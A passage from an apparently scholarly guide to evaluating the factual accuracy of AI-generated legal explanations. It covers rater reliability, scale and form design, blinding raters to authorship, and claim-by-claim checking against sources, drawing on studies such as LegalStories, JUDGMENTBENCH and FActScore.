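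Inexperience doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, since the American professors taught the subject and still reached only 0.58. The problem also occurs outside law. *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (Diederich, French and Carlton, 1961) reports that when many judges graded the same student papers, more than half the variation in grades was random error or the preferences of individual readers.

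### How averaging improves reliability

A panel's average is more reliable than a single rating because the raters' individual errors partly cancel out. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the size of the improvement.

Suppose each score is the sum of two parts, the text's real quality, as raters in general would see it, and an error that belongs to the individual rater. Let *T* be the variance of the real quality across texts, and *E* the variance of the errors. Variance is the square of the standard deviation. The reliability of one rater is the share of the total variance that comes from the texts:

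$$R = \frac{T}{T + E}$$

If *k* raters score every text and their errors are independent, averaging leaves *T* unchanged but divides *E* by *k*. The reliability of the average is therefore:

$$R_k = \frac{T}{T + E/k}$$

The first equation can be rearranged to give *E* = *T*(1 − *R*)/*R*. Substituting this into the second equation removes both variances:

$$R_k = \frac{kR}{1 + (k-1)R}$$

With the professors' figure of 0.58, two raters would have a reliability of (2 × 0.58)/(1 + 0.58), or 0.73. Three would reach 0.81, and 17 would reach 0.96. The second rater adds about twice as much reliability as the third. A study would need seven raters to reach 0.90.

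The formula also allows a fairer comparison with the two laymen. Under the same assumptions, the average grade of two professors would correlate at about 0.84 with the average of their colleagues, well above the laymen's 0.63.

These figures are too optimistic for explanations that all get similar scores. The 0.58 came from exam answers that ranged from poor to very good, which made *T* large. GPT-4's stories in LegalStories mostly scored between 4 and 5 for factuality. When the texts differ less, *T* shrinks, and if *E* stays the same, reliability falls.

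For example, set the total variance in the 1968 study at 1, so that *T* is 0.58 and *E* is 0.42. If a new set of texts has half the standard deviation in quality, *T* falls to a quarter of its old value, 0.145. The reliability of one rater is then 0.145/(0.145 + 0.42), or 0.26:

| Raters per text | Texts as varied as the 1968 answers | Texts half as varied |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.41 |
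| 3 | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| 17 | 0.96 | 0.85 |

If every text were equally good, reliability would be zero for a panel of any size, because there would be no real differences to detect. Researchers should therefore estimate *R* from a pilot with their own explanations instead of using a value from law exams.

Raters' errors may also not be independent. If all three raters learned the same outdated rule, they will make the same mistake, which will be counted in the formula as part of the text's real quality. Adding raters with the same training does not correct this.

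### More raters or more texts

Most research teams can pay for a fixed number of ratings and have to decide how to divide them among texts. If the aim is to estimate a model's average score, it is usually better to rate more texts than to collect more ratings of each.

The reason follows from the same two variances. With *n* texts and *k* ratings of each, the variance of the overall average is:

$$\frac{T}{n} + \frac{E}{nk}$$

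The total number of ratings is *nk*, so a fixed budget fixes the second part. The first part gets smaller only if *n* grows. For a budget of 300 ratings, with a single-rater reliability of 0.58 and a standard deviation of 0.69 for individual scores, as in LegalStories, the results are:

| Texts | Ratings per text | Standard error of the average, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 0.04 |
| 150 | 2 | 0.05 |
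| 100 | 3 | 0.06 |
| 30 | 10 | 0.10 |

The standard error is the typical distance between the study's average and the one it would get with unlimited texts and raters.

Two recent papers support spreading ratings across more items, with fewer ratings of each. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) examined how often a repeated study would rank the same systems in the same order. Studies with one rating per document gave consistently more stable rankings than studies with two ratings each of half as many documents. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) used three collections of emotion labels to test how well a few people's labels predict those of a larger panel. Spreading a fixed budget across more items did better than concentrating it on fewer in all 15 budget settings tested, and the advantage was statistically significant in 14.

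Other research supports collecting more ratings per item, even if fewer items are rated. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) simulated comparisons of two AI models, based on seven datasets. For a fixed total number of ratings, collecting as many as 100 per item could make the results more reproducible than collecting fewer ratings of more items. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that the best number of ratings per item rises when the analysis accounts for each rater's habits across items, from 9 to 20 for a dataset of toxic comments.

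The studies probably conflict because they measured different things. Whether a comment is toxic is partly a matter of opinion, so researchers need many people's views on each comment to know how closely a model matches the range of human opinion. A statement about an appeal deadline is either right or wrong, and one lawyer's careful check is more useful than 100 quick opinions. For measuring the average accuracy of explanations, the case for rating more texts is stronger than the case for using more raters per text.

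Collecting more than one rating per text still has advantages. A publisher deciding whether each explanation is fit to print needs a reliable score for that explanation, not just for the model. More raters may also catch more errors. A study can measure agreement between raters only if at least some texts have two or more ratings. One sensible design gives most texts a single rating and sends a random subset to a full panel.

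Preparing each text also costs money, for instance if a lawyer checks its source text first. Suppose this preparation costs *c* times as much as one rating. The cost of the study is then proportional to *n*(*c* + *k*), and the lowest variance for a given cost comes from:

$$k = \sqrt{c \times \frac{E}{T}}$$

With a reliability of 0.58, *E*/*T* is 0.72. If preparing a text costs as much as ten ratings, the best number of raters is about 2.7, so three per text would be reasonable. One rater per text is enough if preparation is free.

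The total number of raters matters separately from the number per text. If one person rated all 300 texts, that person's severity would affect the entire average, and adding texts would not reduce the effect, so it is better to divide the texts among many raters. When the study compares models, each rater should score the same number of explanations from each, so that a strict rater lowers every model's average by about the same amount.

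Another option is to add a third rater only when the first two differ too much. Bavaria does this in its state law exam. Two examiners grade each script, and their average counts if they are no more than two points apart. If the difference is larger, a third examiner also grades the script. Given the spread that Hufeld measured, roughly one script in three would need a third grade, so the average would be about 2.3 grades per script instead of three. The first two raters should not see each other's scores, because Nagl notes that graders tend to move toward a grade they have already seen.

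### Training the raters

Written criteria alone do not make raters consistent. Nagl cites British research in which law markers with shared criteria were still inconsistent because nobody had brought them together to compare their marking. Feustel and colleagues gave their raters detailed guidelines and a page of worked examples, but agreement on factual correctness was still close to zero. More specific criteria can help. In *KI-Unterstützung und Rohpunkteschemata*, Strecker, Hähnchen and colleagues (2025) conclude that marking law exams with a points scheme is more objective. But raters also need to practice applying the criteria and find out where they went wrong.

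Training can start with practice items that have known answers, such as the chair story from LegalStories. A trainee would answer the five questions about it, then see the reference answers and the reasons for them. A trainee who missed the difference between "a high chance" and "substantial certainty" would learn to check the stated rule as well as the events in the story. The practice set should also include explanations with no mistakes, or trainees will learn to find fault where there is none.

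The next step is calibration, in which all the raters score the same texts. They should work alone at first, because discussion beforehand would hide their differences. They then go through the disagreements, and the researcher rewrites any instruction that two people read differently. A second round with new texts shows whether the changes worked. The calibration texts should not count toward the study's results.

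Calibration matters most when raters come from different backgrounds. *KαLOS finds Consensus* (2026) simulated people labeling objects in images. Adding raters improved consensus quickly at first, but the gains leveled off after about six to eight raters. Consensus was noticeably lower, even with more raters, when they split into two groups of similar size with different conventions. A panel of British and American lawyers could have the same problem if they understand a term differently.

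During calibration, raters may adopt the opinion of whoever leads the discussion. If that person is wrong about the law, the raters will agree more but their ratings will be less accurate. Raters should therefore settle disputes about the law by checking the legal authorities, not by voting. If the authorities really conflict, raters should learn to mark the point as unsettled.

Raters may also become stricter during the study as they learn what to look for, or more lenient as they tire. To detect this, the researcher can mix in texts that look like the others but have known scores. At least two specialists should agree on those scores beforehand, after having time to research the law. Nagl reports that high-stakes exams hide pre-scored answers among the rest in this way. They also calibrate graders on a shared set of answers, use two independent grades and have a procedure for settling disagreements.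 The NextGen bar exam, the new American licensing exam for lawyers, is adopting such safeguards for its written answers.

A few hidden texts will reveal only large changes in a rater's scoring. If a rater's scores typically miss the known score by half a point, the average error over five hidden texts has a standard error of about 0.22 points, so a drift of 0.2 would be too small to detect. With 20 hidden texts, the standard error falls to 0.11. When a rater has clearly drifted, the researcher can repeat the calibration and have someone else rescore the texts scored since the last satisfactory check. Random order helps guard against smaller changes, because it keeps one model's explanations from all coming at the end, when raters are most tired.

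## Designing the rating scale and the form

Even well-trained raters can produce useless data if the form collects the wrong kind of answer. Raters can give a text an absolute score, such as 4 out of 5, or answer yes-or-no questions about it. They can also compare two texts and choose the better one, which researchers call comparative judgment or pairwise comparison.

Suppose a rater judges the chair story from LegalStories. A score of 3 for accuracy would show that the rater was dissatisfied, but not why. If the form asked whether any statement conflicts with the definition, a "yes" would show that the rater had found an error. If the rater preferred the story to another model's version, both versions might still misstate the law.

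The mathematics of comparisons makes this limit exact. Researchers usually turn choices into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each text a strength, θ. The probability that a rater prefers text *i* to text *j* is then:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i} + e^{\theta_j}}$$

Adding 1 to every strength multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by *e*, so the probabilities stay the same. The choices show how far apart the texts are, but ten accurate explanations and ten false ones could produce the same pattern of choices. A study that must report how many explanations are wrong therefore needs scores or yes-or-no answers. Comparisons may be enough if the aim is only to choose between two models.

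### Comparisons against rubrics

*JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested rating by comparison against rating by rubric with 51 lawyers, who had a median of ten years' experience. The 30 tasks came from a collection that Harvey, a legal AI company, uses to represent work at large law firms. They included drafting a checklist for closing a stock purchase and explaining how a statute on kickbacks defines "remuneration."

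Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote texts for each task at three quality levels: excellent, good and intermediate. The instructions set six qualities (analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgment and nuance) to the same level. The model wrote 50 versions for each task and level, so two lawyers on the same task usually read different texts.

The lawyers alternated between the two methods from one task to the next. On a rubric task, they scored one text from each level with a rubric that legal experts had written for that task. The rubrics gave points for required content and took points off for faults such as hallucinations. On a comparison task, the lawyers chose the better text in each of the three possible pairs, and the form did not allow ties. They produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 choices:

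| Measure | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling the lawyers' judgments on each task | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Individual judgments that put a pair in the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

A rank correlation of 1 means the pooled judgments put the three levels in the intended order, and −1 means they put them in the reverse order. Comparisons scored far higher on this measure and took less than half the time.

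However, the 0.908 comes from a large panel, which made an average of 17 choices for each pair of levels on each task. If each choice is independent and has a 66.9 percent chance of being right, the majority of 17 will be right about 93 percent of the time. A study with three raters per text would benefit much less from pooling. The rubrics gained little even from a large panel. Their pooled scores put a given pair of levels in the intended order on only 53 to 60 percent of tasks.

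When Yang and colleagues compared texts from different levels on a single rubric criterion, about three quarters of the comparisons were ties. If the criterion is whether a memo mentions a contract clause, for instance, the memo earns the same point for a passing mention as for a careful analysis. Better rubrics might have produced fewer ties.

### The effect of length

Text length explains much of the advantage of comparisons. The excellent texts were typically twice as long as the intermediate ones, and the higher-quality text was the longer one in 99.3 percent of the pairs, so a lawyer who always picked the longer text would have been right almost every time.

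To test this, Yang and colleagues asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 of their earlier pairs again. The excellent text stayed the same, but the model had rewritten the weaker one to be longer. The lawyers chose the excellent text 43.7 percent of the time, down from 70.3 percent.

A simple model separates the effect of length, *L*, from the effect of everything else, *Q*. It assumes that being longer helps a text as much as being shorter hurts it:

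$$0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L \qquad 0.437 = 0.5 + Q - L$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives *L* = 0.133, and adding them gives *Q* = 0.070. Length therefore accounts for about 66 percent of the original advantage over chance. This estimate is rough, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 44 to 94 percent. It also isn't a pure measure of bias, because a longer memo may be better if it covers more, and rewriting the weaker text may have changed more than its length.

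The most experienced lawyers agreed least with the intended order. Those with at least 20 years of practice chose the intended text 55.7 percent of the time, compared with 74.3 percent for those with four to seven years. The senior group had only seven lawyers, but they may have valued something other than the six qualities in the instructions.

### What the result means for accuracy

The three levels differed in things such as depth, clarity and coverage. Nobody asked the model to put false statements in the weaker texts or checked that the excellent ones had none. If an excellent memo misstated a deadline and the intermediate one gave it correctly, a lawyer who chose the intermediate memo for that reason would have been marked wrong. The 0.908 therefore shows that lawyers can rank texts by general quality, but it does not measure whether they catch errors.

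The lawyers had little time to catch errors. Some tasks came with documents of more than 100 pages, and the lawyers were told in the instructions that they could judge most texts without reading the documents in full. They took a median of under two minutes for two texts, which suggests that many skimmed.

For accuracy, the more important advantage of rubrics is that another person can check the reasons for a score. If a rater gives no point for naming the event that starts a time limit, a second lawyer can look for it in the text. A rater who only states a preference between two texts gives no reason that can be checked. Yang and colleagues make the same point, and suggest that raters could also use a rubric as a guide when they compare two texts.

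Yes-or-no answers can be very consistent if raters have something definite to compare the text against, as in the Korean fire-safety study. The most useful form for a study of factual accuracy would include a yes-or-no question about whether the text contains a false statement and space for the rater to list each one. Researchers would then calculate a score from the list. A separate comparison can show which text readers would prefer, but it doesn't measure accuracy.

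### How many points the scale needs

Legal studies have used scales of several lengths. *Automating Legal Interpretation with LLMs* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a ten-point scale. Its system, ATRIE, collects court decisions that discuss a vague term in Chinese law, such as "dwelling" in the rules on theft, and has a language model explain the term. For 16 terms, two experts who had passed China's legal qualification exam scored explanations written by ATRIE, by a model that hadn't seen the decisions, and by human experts.

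The experts scored five qualities, including accuracy. For accuracy, ATRIE averaged 7.18, the model without the decisions 7.03, and the human experts 7.68. All 15 averages, for three sources and five qualities, lie between 6.12 and 8.00. The two raters' scores correlated only moderately (0.42). A half-point difference is hard to interpret because the form described only the ends of the scale, as "very poor" and "very good."

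Adding points to a rating scale does not help if raters ignore most of them. In *PROSLEX*, Adhikary, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had four language models predict which sections of the Indian Penal Code applied to a set of facts and explain why. Legal experts scored the explanations from 0 to 4. Of the 196 scores, 174 were a 4 and 17 were a 0. Only five fell in between, so the experts used the five-point scale almost as a yes-or-no question.

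Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues (2025), in *JUDGEBERT*, found a similar problem during a pilot. Five law students in Quebec rated simplified versions of insurance clauses, at first on an eight-level scale of reading difficulty, from children's stories to legal documents. In the pilot, the students mostly chose the "legal documents" level or one below it, so the team switched to four levels. The agreement coefficient was still only 0.18, so a shorter scale didn't solve the problem by itself.

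None of these studies tried scales of different lengths on the same texts. Research on opinion surveys finds that reliability generally improves as scales lengthen to about five or seven points, with only small gains after that. This may not carry over to accuracy ratings, because an explanation either contains a false statement or doesn't, whereas opinions come in degrees.

Arithmetic also suggests that long scales gain little. Suppose a rater has an exact opinion and rounds it to the nearest point. If the points are a distance *w* apart, rounding adds about *w*²/12 to the variance of the scores, which is 0.083 on a scale with whole points. In LegalStories, GPT-4's factuality scores had a standard deviation of 0.69, or a variance of 0.476. If the raters could have given half points, rounding would have added only 0.021, and the standard deviation would have fallen to about 0.64. The formula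 is less exact when many scores are at the top of the scale, but the gain would be small in any case, and would require raters who can tell a 4 from a 4.5.

### Describing every point

If a rating scale describes only its end points, each rater has to decide what a 3 or a 4 means. Describing every point helps only if all the descriptions are of levels of the same quality.

*NYAYAANUMANA and INLEGALLLAMA* (2024) shows the difficulty. Its researchers trained a model, INLegalLlama, to predict whether an Indian court would allow an appeal and to explain the prediction. Legal experts scored the explanations from 1 to 5, with a description for every point. The table paraphrases that scale and sets beside it a version that measures only factual accuracy:

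| Score | INLegalLlama scale | Rewritten scale |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Fully accurate, relevant and possibly better than the expert's explanation | No false statement |
| 4 | Generally accurate and relevant, and comparable to the reference explanation | One minor error and no serious errors |
| 3 | Partly accurate, but lacks critical details | Two or more minor errors and no serious errors |
| 2 | Irrelevant, or misunderstands the judgment | One serious error, with or without minor ones |
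| 1 | Entirely incorrect, or gives no relevant information | Two or more serious errors |

The original scale combines accuracy, relevance, completeness and a comparison with a human expert, so it has the same fault as the completeness scale in LegalStories. For example, an explanation that is accurate and relevant but omits a critical detail doesn't fit any level. It is also unclear how to rate irrelevant explanations, because the article's main text assigns them a 1 and the full description assigns them a 2.

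The scores are therefore hard to interpret. On a set of 54 cases, experts gave INLegalLlama's explanations an average score of 3.67 and those of LLaMA 2, the model it was based on, 3.65. Yet INLegalLlama predicted 72 percent of the outcomes correctly, and LLaMA 2 only 43 percent. The rated explanations may not come from the same runs as these predictions, but if they do, the experts gave almost the same score to a model that was wrong far more often.

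The PROSLEX scale measures only how well an explanation supports the statute the model predicted, not whether the explanation is true. A 4 means that it "directly and completely supports the predicted statute." If a model predicted the wrong section and described the facts to fit that section, a rater could follow the instructions and give the explanation a 4.

On the rewritten scale, every combination of errors has exactly one score. The scale also needs a written definition of "serious", such as an error that could lead the reader to a wrong conclusion about what the law requires. Raters should count a repeated mistake only once and record omissions under a separate question about completeness. The explanations should be of similar length, because longer ones have more opportunities for error.

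The chair story would score 2 because its wrong threshold, though it appears twice, is one serious error. If the details about the injured woman were also false, they would be minor errors and the score would stay at 2.

### A scale that already counted errors

Counting errors doesn't guarantee that raters will agree. For their main rating, Beauchemin and colleagues asked the law students how well each simplified clause kept the legal meaning of the original. The students first placed the clause in one of three bands on a ten-point scale: 7 to 10 for accurate, 2 to 6 for imprecise, and 1 for obviously wrong. They then started from the top of the band and took off a point for each hallucination, omission, confusion or inconsistent use of a term.

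The agreement coefficient for this rating was 0.10. Two of the five students gave the lowest score much more often than the others did. The task was hard because the students saw each clause without the rest of the contract and had at most five minutes for it, but the procedure probably lowered agreement further, since a rater's first impression can affect the score more than the errors do. A clause with two errors scores 8 if the rater first thinks it accurate and 4 if the rater first thinks it imprecise.

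Each error also lowered the score by one point, however serious it was, and the types of error had to be distinguished carefully. The researchers point out that in Quebec law a bicycle is a vehicle but not an automobile. Yet a simplification that replaced "automobile" with "vehicle" throughout did not count as an inconsistency, so a student would have taken off a point only if they recognized it as a confusion.

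The rewritten scale avoids the problem of first impressions if raters never choose a score themselves. They list the errors and mark each as minor or serious, and the form calculates the score. Raters can still miss errors or disagree about which are serious, so a pilot is necessary. But if two raters' scores differ, the researcher can compare their lists to see why.

### Treating ordered answers as numbers

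The levels of a rating scale have an order, but the distances between them are usually unknown. On the rewritten scale, a 3 means small slips and a 2 means a mistake that could harm the reader. That is probably a bigger step than from 5 to 4, but the two steps count equally in an average.

This can reverse a result. Suppose two models each write ten explanations:

| Model | Scores | Average | Explanations with a serious error |
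|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ten 4s | 4.0 | 0 |
| B | Seven 5s and three 2s | 4.1 | 3 |

Model B has the higher average, although three of its ten explanations could mislead a reader about the law. B's lead is even larger on the median, or middle score, at 5 against 4. If the researcher had numbered the same five levels 10, 9, 8, 2 and 1, the levels would have kept their order, but A would have averaged 9.0 and B 7.6. Nothing in the scale shows which numbering is right, so which model has the higher average depends on an arbitrary decision.

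An average can also fall close to a rating that was rarely given. In the study by Adhikary and colleagues, Meta's Llama 3.1 averaged 3.16, close to the 3 that marks a mostly aligned explanation. Only one of its 49 explanations received a 3. Thirty-eight received a 4 and ten received a 0, in some cases because the model gave no explanation. A reader who saw only the average would expect many slightly flawed explanations instead of a few complete failures.

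Studies can avoid this problem by reporting how many explanations fall at each level. On the rewritten scale, a rating of 1 or 2 means at least one serious error, and the share of explanations with such an error stays the same however the levels are numbered. Averages are still convenient for comparing large groups of texts, but a difference between averages isn't reliable if it disappears under another reasonable numbering.

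### An answer for raters who cannot judge

Some explanations will fall outside a rater's knowledge even if the researcher has carefully matched them to the rater's specialty. Yang and colleagues let lawyers skip any task they were uncomfortable with, for instance because it was outside their practice area. Depending on the task, the lawyers skipped between 0 and 22 percent of the assignments they reached. The task they skipped most often was summarizing a credit agreement for a securities filing. Without the option to skip, many of the lawyers who used it would presumably have answered anyway.

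A form for rating accuracy should offer "cannot judge" next to the scores for each question, because a rater may be able to judge faithfulness but not truth. This option has to be separate from the middle of the scale, because if uncertain raters choose 3, the data will record small errors that nobody found.

When a rater can't judge a text, the form can include a short question about why. If the rater doesn't know the field, the researcher can send the text to someone who does. If the rater ran out of time, the time limit may be too short. If the rater says the law is unsettled, that is a judgment, and it belongs with the questions on contested points.

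The researcher can't leave out the explanations that raters were unable to judge, because those may be the ones most likely to be wrong. Suppose raters can judge 80 of 100 explanations and find a serious error in eight. The error rate among the judged explanations is 10 percent, but the rate for all 100 could be from 8 to 28 percent, even if the raters made no mistakes. A study should report that range and the number of explanations nobody could judge.

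People also use an escape option to save effort. A rater who picks it far more often than others with similar training may need to be reminded when to use it, or may need to be replaced.

### Asking for reasons

Many forms require a score but not a reason. In JUDGMENTBENCH, comments were optional.

The PROSLEX study shows why experts should give a reason for each score. Section 201 of the Indian Penal Code punishes people who make evidence of a crime disappear. One published explanation under that section concerns claimants seeking 12 percent additional compensation, apparently in a land dispute, and it received a 4. Another, about someone handing a severed part of a head to an accused man, received a 0, although it sounds much more relevant to destroying evidence. Someone may have swapped the two scores when preparing the table, or the expert may have known something about the cases, and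 a one-line reason beside each score would have settled the question.

A useful reason includes the exact words at fault, what the text should have said, and the authority that supports the correction. For the chair story, the rater could mark "a high chance," write "substantial certainty" and cite the definition, so that another lawyer could check the correction in a minute.

If a form asks for reasons only when a rater finds an error, the top score is the quickest answer, and tired raters may choose it to save time. Raters who find no errors should also have to enter something, such as which statements they looked up and where. This also helps show whether a lawyer who gave the top score checked the explanation or just thought it sounded right.

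Asking raters to give reasons adds to the cost of a study, but not always by much. LegalStories paid $15 an hour, so an extra minute for each of the 303 story ratings would have cost about $76. The commercial recruiter in JUDGMENTBENCH typically paid its lawyers $100 to $150 an hour, and at those rates the same extra time would cost between $500 and $760.

### The order of the questions and the source text

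A rater's overall impression of a text can influence scores on separate criteria, which psychologists call a halo effect. A rater who has just praised a story as clear and enjoyable may be reluctant to call it false. Questions about errors should therefore come before questions about style, and any overall score should come last. This order is a precaution, since no legal study discussed here has tested different orders on the same texts. The form used by Beauchemin and colleagues instead asked for a general verdict on legal meaning before the search for errors.

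The form should show the source text when raters are judging faithfulness, because they can't do that without it and shouldn't have to rely on memory. For a short definition, the form can show the source and the explanation side by side. For a long judgment or contract, it can link each part of the explanation to the relevant passage, but the rest of the document has to remain available because a definition on another page can change what a clause means. The Quebec law students had no way to look for such a definition.

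When raters judge truth, however, a visible source text may lead them to approve an explanation that repeats the source's mistakes. Splitting the form into two screens helps prevent this. The first screen shows the explanation and the source text, and the rater marks every conflict and addition. The second screen hides the source text, and the rater checks statements of law against statutes and judgments for the named place and date. If a lawyer has already approved the source text, the second screen only needs to show the conflicts and additions.

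Raters should be able to correct an earlier answer if their research changes their mind. The form can save both answers, because many changes would suggest the first screen was unclear.

### Hiding who wrote the text

Raters should not know which model wrote an explanation, or whether a person wrote it. Harasta, Novotná and Savelka (2024), in *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI*, showed how much this knowledge can matter. They wrote two documents in which a tenant acknowledges owing rent, one of about 200 words and a more detailed one of about 250. Both met the requirements of Czech law and were written without AI.

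The raters were 33 lawyers and 42 law students. One group saw the brief document with the label "AI-generated" and the detailed one with the label "human-crafted," and the other group saw the labels reversed. Everyone scored both documents from 1 to 5 for correctness:

| Document | Average when labeled human | Average when labeled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Brief | 4.50 | 4.00 |
| Detailed | 4.87 | 4.44 |

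Across both documents, the average score was 4.69 with the human label and 4.21 with the AI label. Thirty-five people scored the document labeled human higher, seven scored the one labeled AI higher, and 33 scored them equally. The gap looked larger for students than for lawyers, but that difference could be due to chance.

One weakness of the design is that the form always put the questions about the AI-labeled document first, which mixed the effect of the label with the effect of the order. If raters tend to score the first document more strictly, part of the gap comes from the order. Reversing the order for half of each group would have separated the two effects.

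Even so, the gap of almost half a point is large for this field. In LegalStories, GPT-4 scored 0.40 points higher than GPT-3.5 on factuality for the 20 doctrines that both explained. The documents and raters differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a visible label could plausibly create or hide a difference of that size.

If every text in a study comes from a model, telling raters this may lower all the scores without favoring one model. Comparisons between models would then be more reliable than the absolute scores. If the study also includes texts by people, the instructions can honestly say that some texts may come from AI without saying which.

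Raters may still recognise AI-written explanations after the labels are removed. Luo and colleagues shuffled the explanations before their two experts scored them, but ATRIE's explanations followed a fixed format, with five examples of cases where the term applied and five where it didn't. The human explanations came from a legal website and from law firms' online accounts, so the experts could probably often tell them apart. Giving all the texts the same headings, typeface and approximate length makes them harder to distinguish. At the end of the form, raters can guess whether a person or an AI wrote each text. If half the texts are by people and raters guess right much more than half the time, they can still tell the two kinds apart.

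Each rater should get the texts in a different random order. When raters compare two texts, the form should randomize which one comes first or appears on the left, since some raters will favor one position. When several models explain the same doctrine, a rater may learn the law from the first explanation and judge the later ones more strictly. The researcher can give each rater only one explanation per doctrine, or have each model come first equally often.

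## Checking an explanation claim by claim against its sources

A claim-by-claim check asks for a verdict on each claim, meaning each single statement that a rater can check by itself, and for the evidence behind the verdict. It has five steps:

1. Split the explanation into claims.
2. Find the authority for each claim, such as a statute, a judgment or a passage in the source text.
3. Label the claim, for example as supported, contradicted or not found.
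4. Record the passage that decided the label.
5. List anything the explanation should have included but left out.

Suppose a model writes: "If you lose a civil case in federal court, you normally have 30 days to appeal, or 60 days if a federal agency is a party. Courts cannot extend the deadline." The rater's record might look like this:

| Claim | Passage in the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure | Label |
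|---|---|---|
| The normal limit is 30 days | Rule 4(a)(1)(A) sets 30 days | Supported |
| The limit is 60 days if a federal agency is a party | Rule 4(a)(1)(B) sets 60 days | Supported |
| Courts cannot extend the deadline | Rule 4(a)(5) lets the trial court extend it for good cause or excusable neglect | Contradicted |
| (The time runs from the entry of the judgment) | Rule 4(a)(1) | Missing |

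Nothing in the explanation points to the last row, so the rater has to find it by working from the authority to the explanation. Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025), in *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, asked four lawyers how they review another lawyer's work. One searches the contract for keywords from the question, then scrolls through the whole document. Another counts items, so if there are five exceptions, the answer has to contain all five.

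The prototype in *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* starts from a list of the facts in a witness's testimony, each with its page and line numbers, and shows which ones a summary covers fully, partly or not at all. In the paper's example of a weak citation, a sentence in a summary values a life insurance policy at $10 million, but the cited lines give the amount without mentioning life insurance. A rater who treats that sentence as one claim needs a "partly supported" label, while a rater who splits it in two can mark one claim as supported and the other as unsupported.

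### How the method developed

In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021), Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues proposed a test for whether a source supports a statement. The rater first decides whether the statement is understandable in its context. If it is, the rater decides whether it would be right to say "According to this source," followed by the statement. In their example, a chatbot says "he was 25 years old," which in context means that George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. A source that gives his date of birth and the album's release date supports this, although the rater has to work out his age from the two dates.

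Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left out whether the source is right or reliable, so their test measures only faithfulness.

Whole sentences are often too large a unit for the test. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, had models write short biographies and found that a sentence by ChatGPT contained 4.4 pieces of information on average. In 40 percent of the sentences, some pieces were supported and others weren't. They therefore split the biographies into "atomic facts," short sentences with one piece of information each. Fact-checkers compared each fact with Wikipedia and labeled it supported, not supported or irrelevant. The score is the share of supported facts:

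$$\text{FActScore} = \frac{\text{supported facts}}{\text{all facts in the text}}$$

Two people labeled the same facts in a tenth of the texts and agreed on 88 to 96 percent of them, depending on the model. About 70 percent of the disagreements arose because it was debatable whether Wikipedia supported the fact.

The formula rests on three assumptions: whether the source supports a claim is never debatable, all facts are equally important, and the source does not contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source successor, keeps them. These assumptions hold fairly well for biographies but often fail in law, where courts disagree and a wrong deadline does more harm than a wrong case name. Min and colleagues say that the method does not suit debatable facts or sources that often conflict.

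Malaviya, Lee and colleagues (2023) recruited 484 experts from 32 fields, including law, for *ExpertQA*. The experts wrote questions from their own work and then judged the answers of several AI systems. For each claim, they judged whether the cited source supported it, whether every word was correct, whether it was relevant and whether the source was reliable. Each claim was a whole sentence, because smaller claims would have cost much more to judge. About 31 percent of the claims in law lacked full support from their sources, though this rate is out of date because the systems date from 2023. The experts were cautious, calling only just over half of all claims "definitely correct." Malaviya and colleagues suggest that it is hard to be more confident in a short time.

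Later researchers have questioned whether smaller claims are better. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) gives the example "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban." This splits into one claim for each state, but a rater could keep going, to "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists." The paper drops the requirement that claims be as small as possible and instead requires that each one follow from the text, make sense by itself and keep the meaning it had in context.

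Keeping a claim's meaning usually requires adding words, but this can put too many facts into one claim. If a claim with three facts turns out to be false, the rater can't tell which fact is wrong. *Molecular Facts* (2024) tested two automatic ways of adding context. One produced claims with unnecessary facts in 9.6 percent of cases, and the other in 1.7 percent.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) illustrates current practice well. A language model splits each sentence into claims, replaces pronouns and incomplete names, restores missing references to time, cause and comparison, adds necessary background, and checks that each claim is specific enough to verify. People label the claims only after these steps.

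### Checking citations in explanations of statutory terms

In *Explaining Legal Concepts with Augmented Large Language Models (GPT-4)*, Savelka, Ashley and colleagues (2023) applied such checks to legal explanations. They asked GPT-4 to explain how courts had interpreted 42 terms from federal statutes, such as "navigation equipment" and "fermented liquor." For each term, it wrote a one-sentence explanation and another of about ten sentences, first using only what it had learned in training and then with relevant sentences from court decisions included in its instructions. The team arranged the resulting 168 explanations in 84 pairs, each containing two explanations of the same length, one written with the court sentences and one without.

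Two legal scholars, both co-authors of the paper, compared the pairs of explanations. They saw the two explanations in each pair in random order and did not know how the systems worked. They chose the better one, or neither, on each of five qualities: factuality, clarity, relevance, richness of information and focus. They also had to confirm that every cited case existed.

The explanations written without court sentences looked very good, and a large majority of the cited cases were real. But the scholars could not find some of the cases, and what GPT-4 wrote about the real ones was often invented. Other cases had nothing to do with the term. Savelka and colleagues give no counts, so the study doesn't provide an error rate.

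Their published example shows how little a careful reader can learn about an explanation's accuracy from the text alone. GPT-4's short explanation of "navigation equipment" says that courts have "generally construed" the term broadly, while its long explanation says that the term "has not been extensively litigated." These statements are hard to reconcile, but each sounds plausible alone. Both explanations cite a 2008 case between the United States and the company Evergreen International, but the short one attributes it to a federal appeals court and the long one to a trial court in New York.

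When GPT-4 had the court sentences, the scholars found no invented cases and no misdescribed ones. They never preferred the version without them on factuality. However, they found other faults, which correspond to the conditions for legal warrant set out by Taranukhin and Shwartz:

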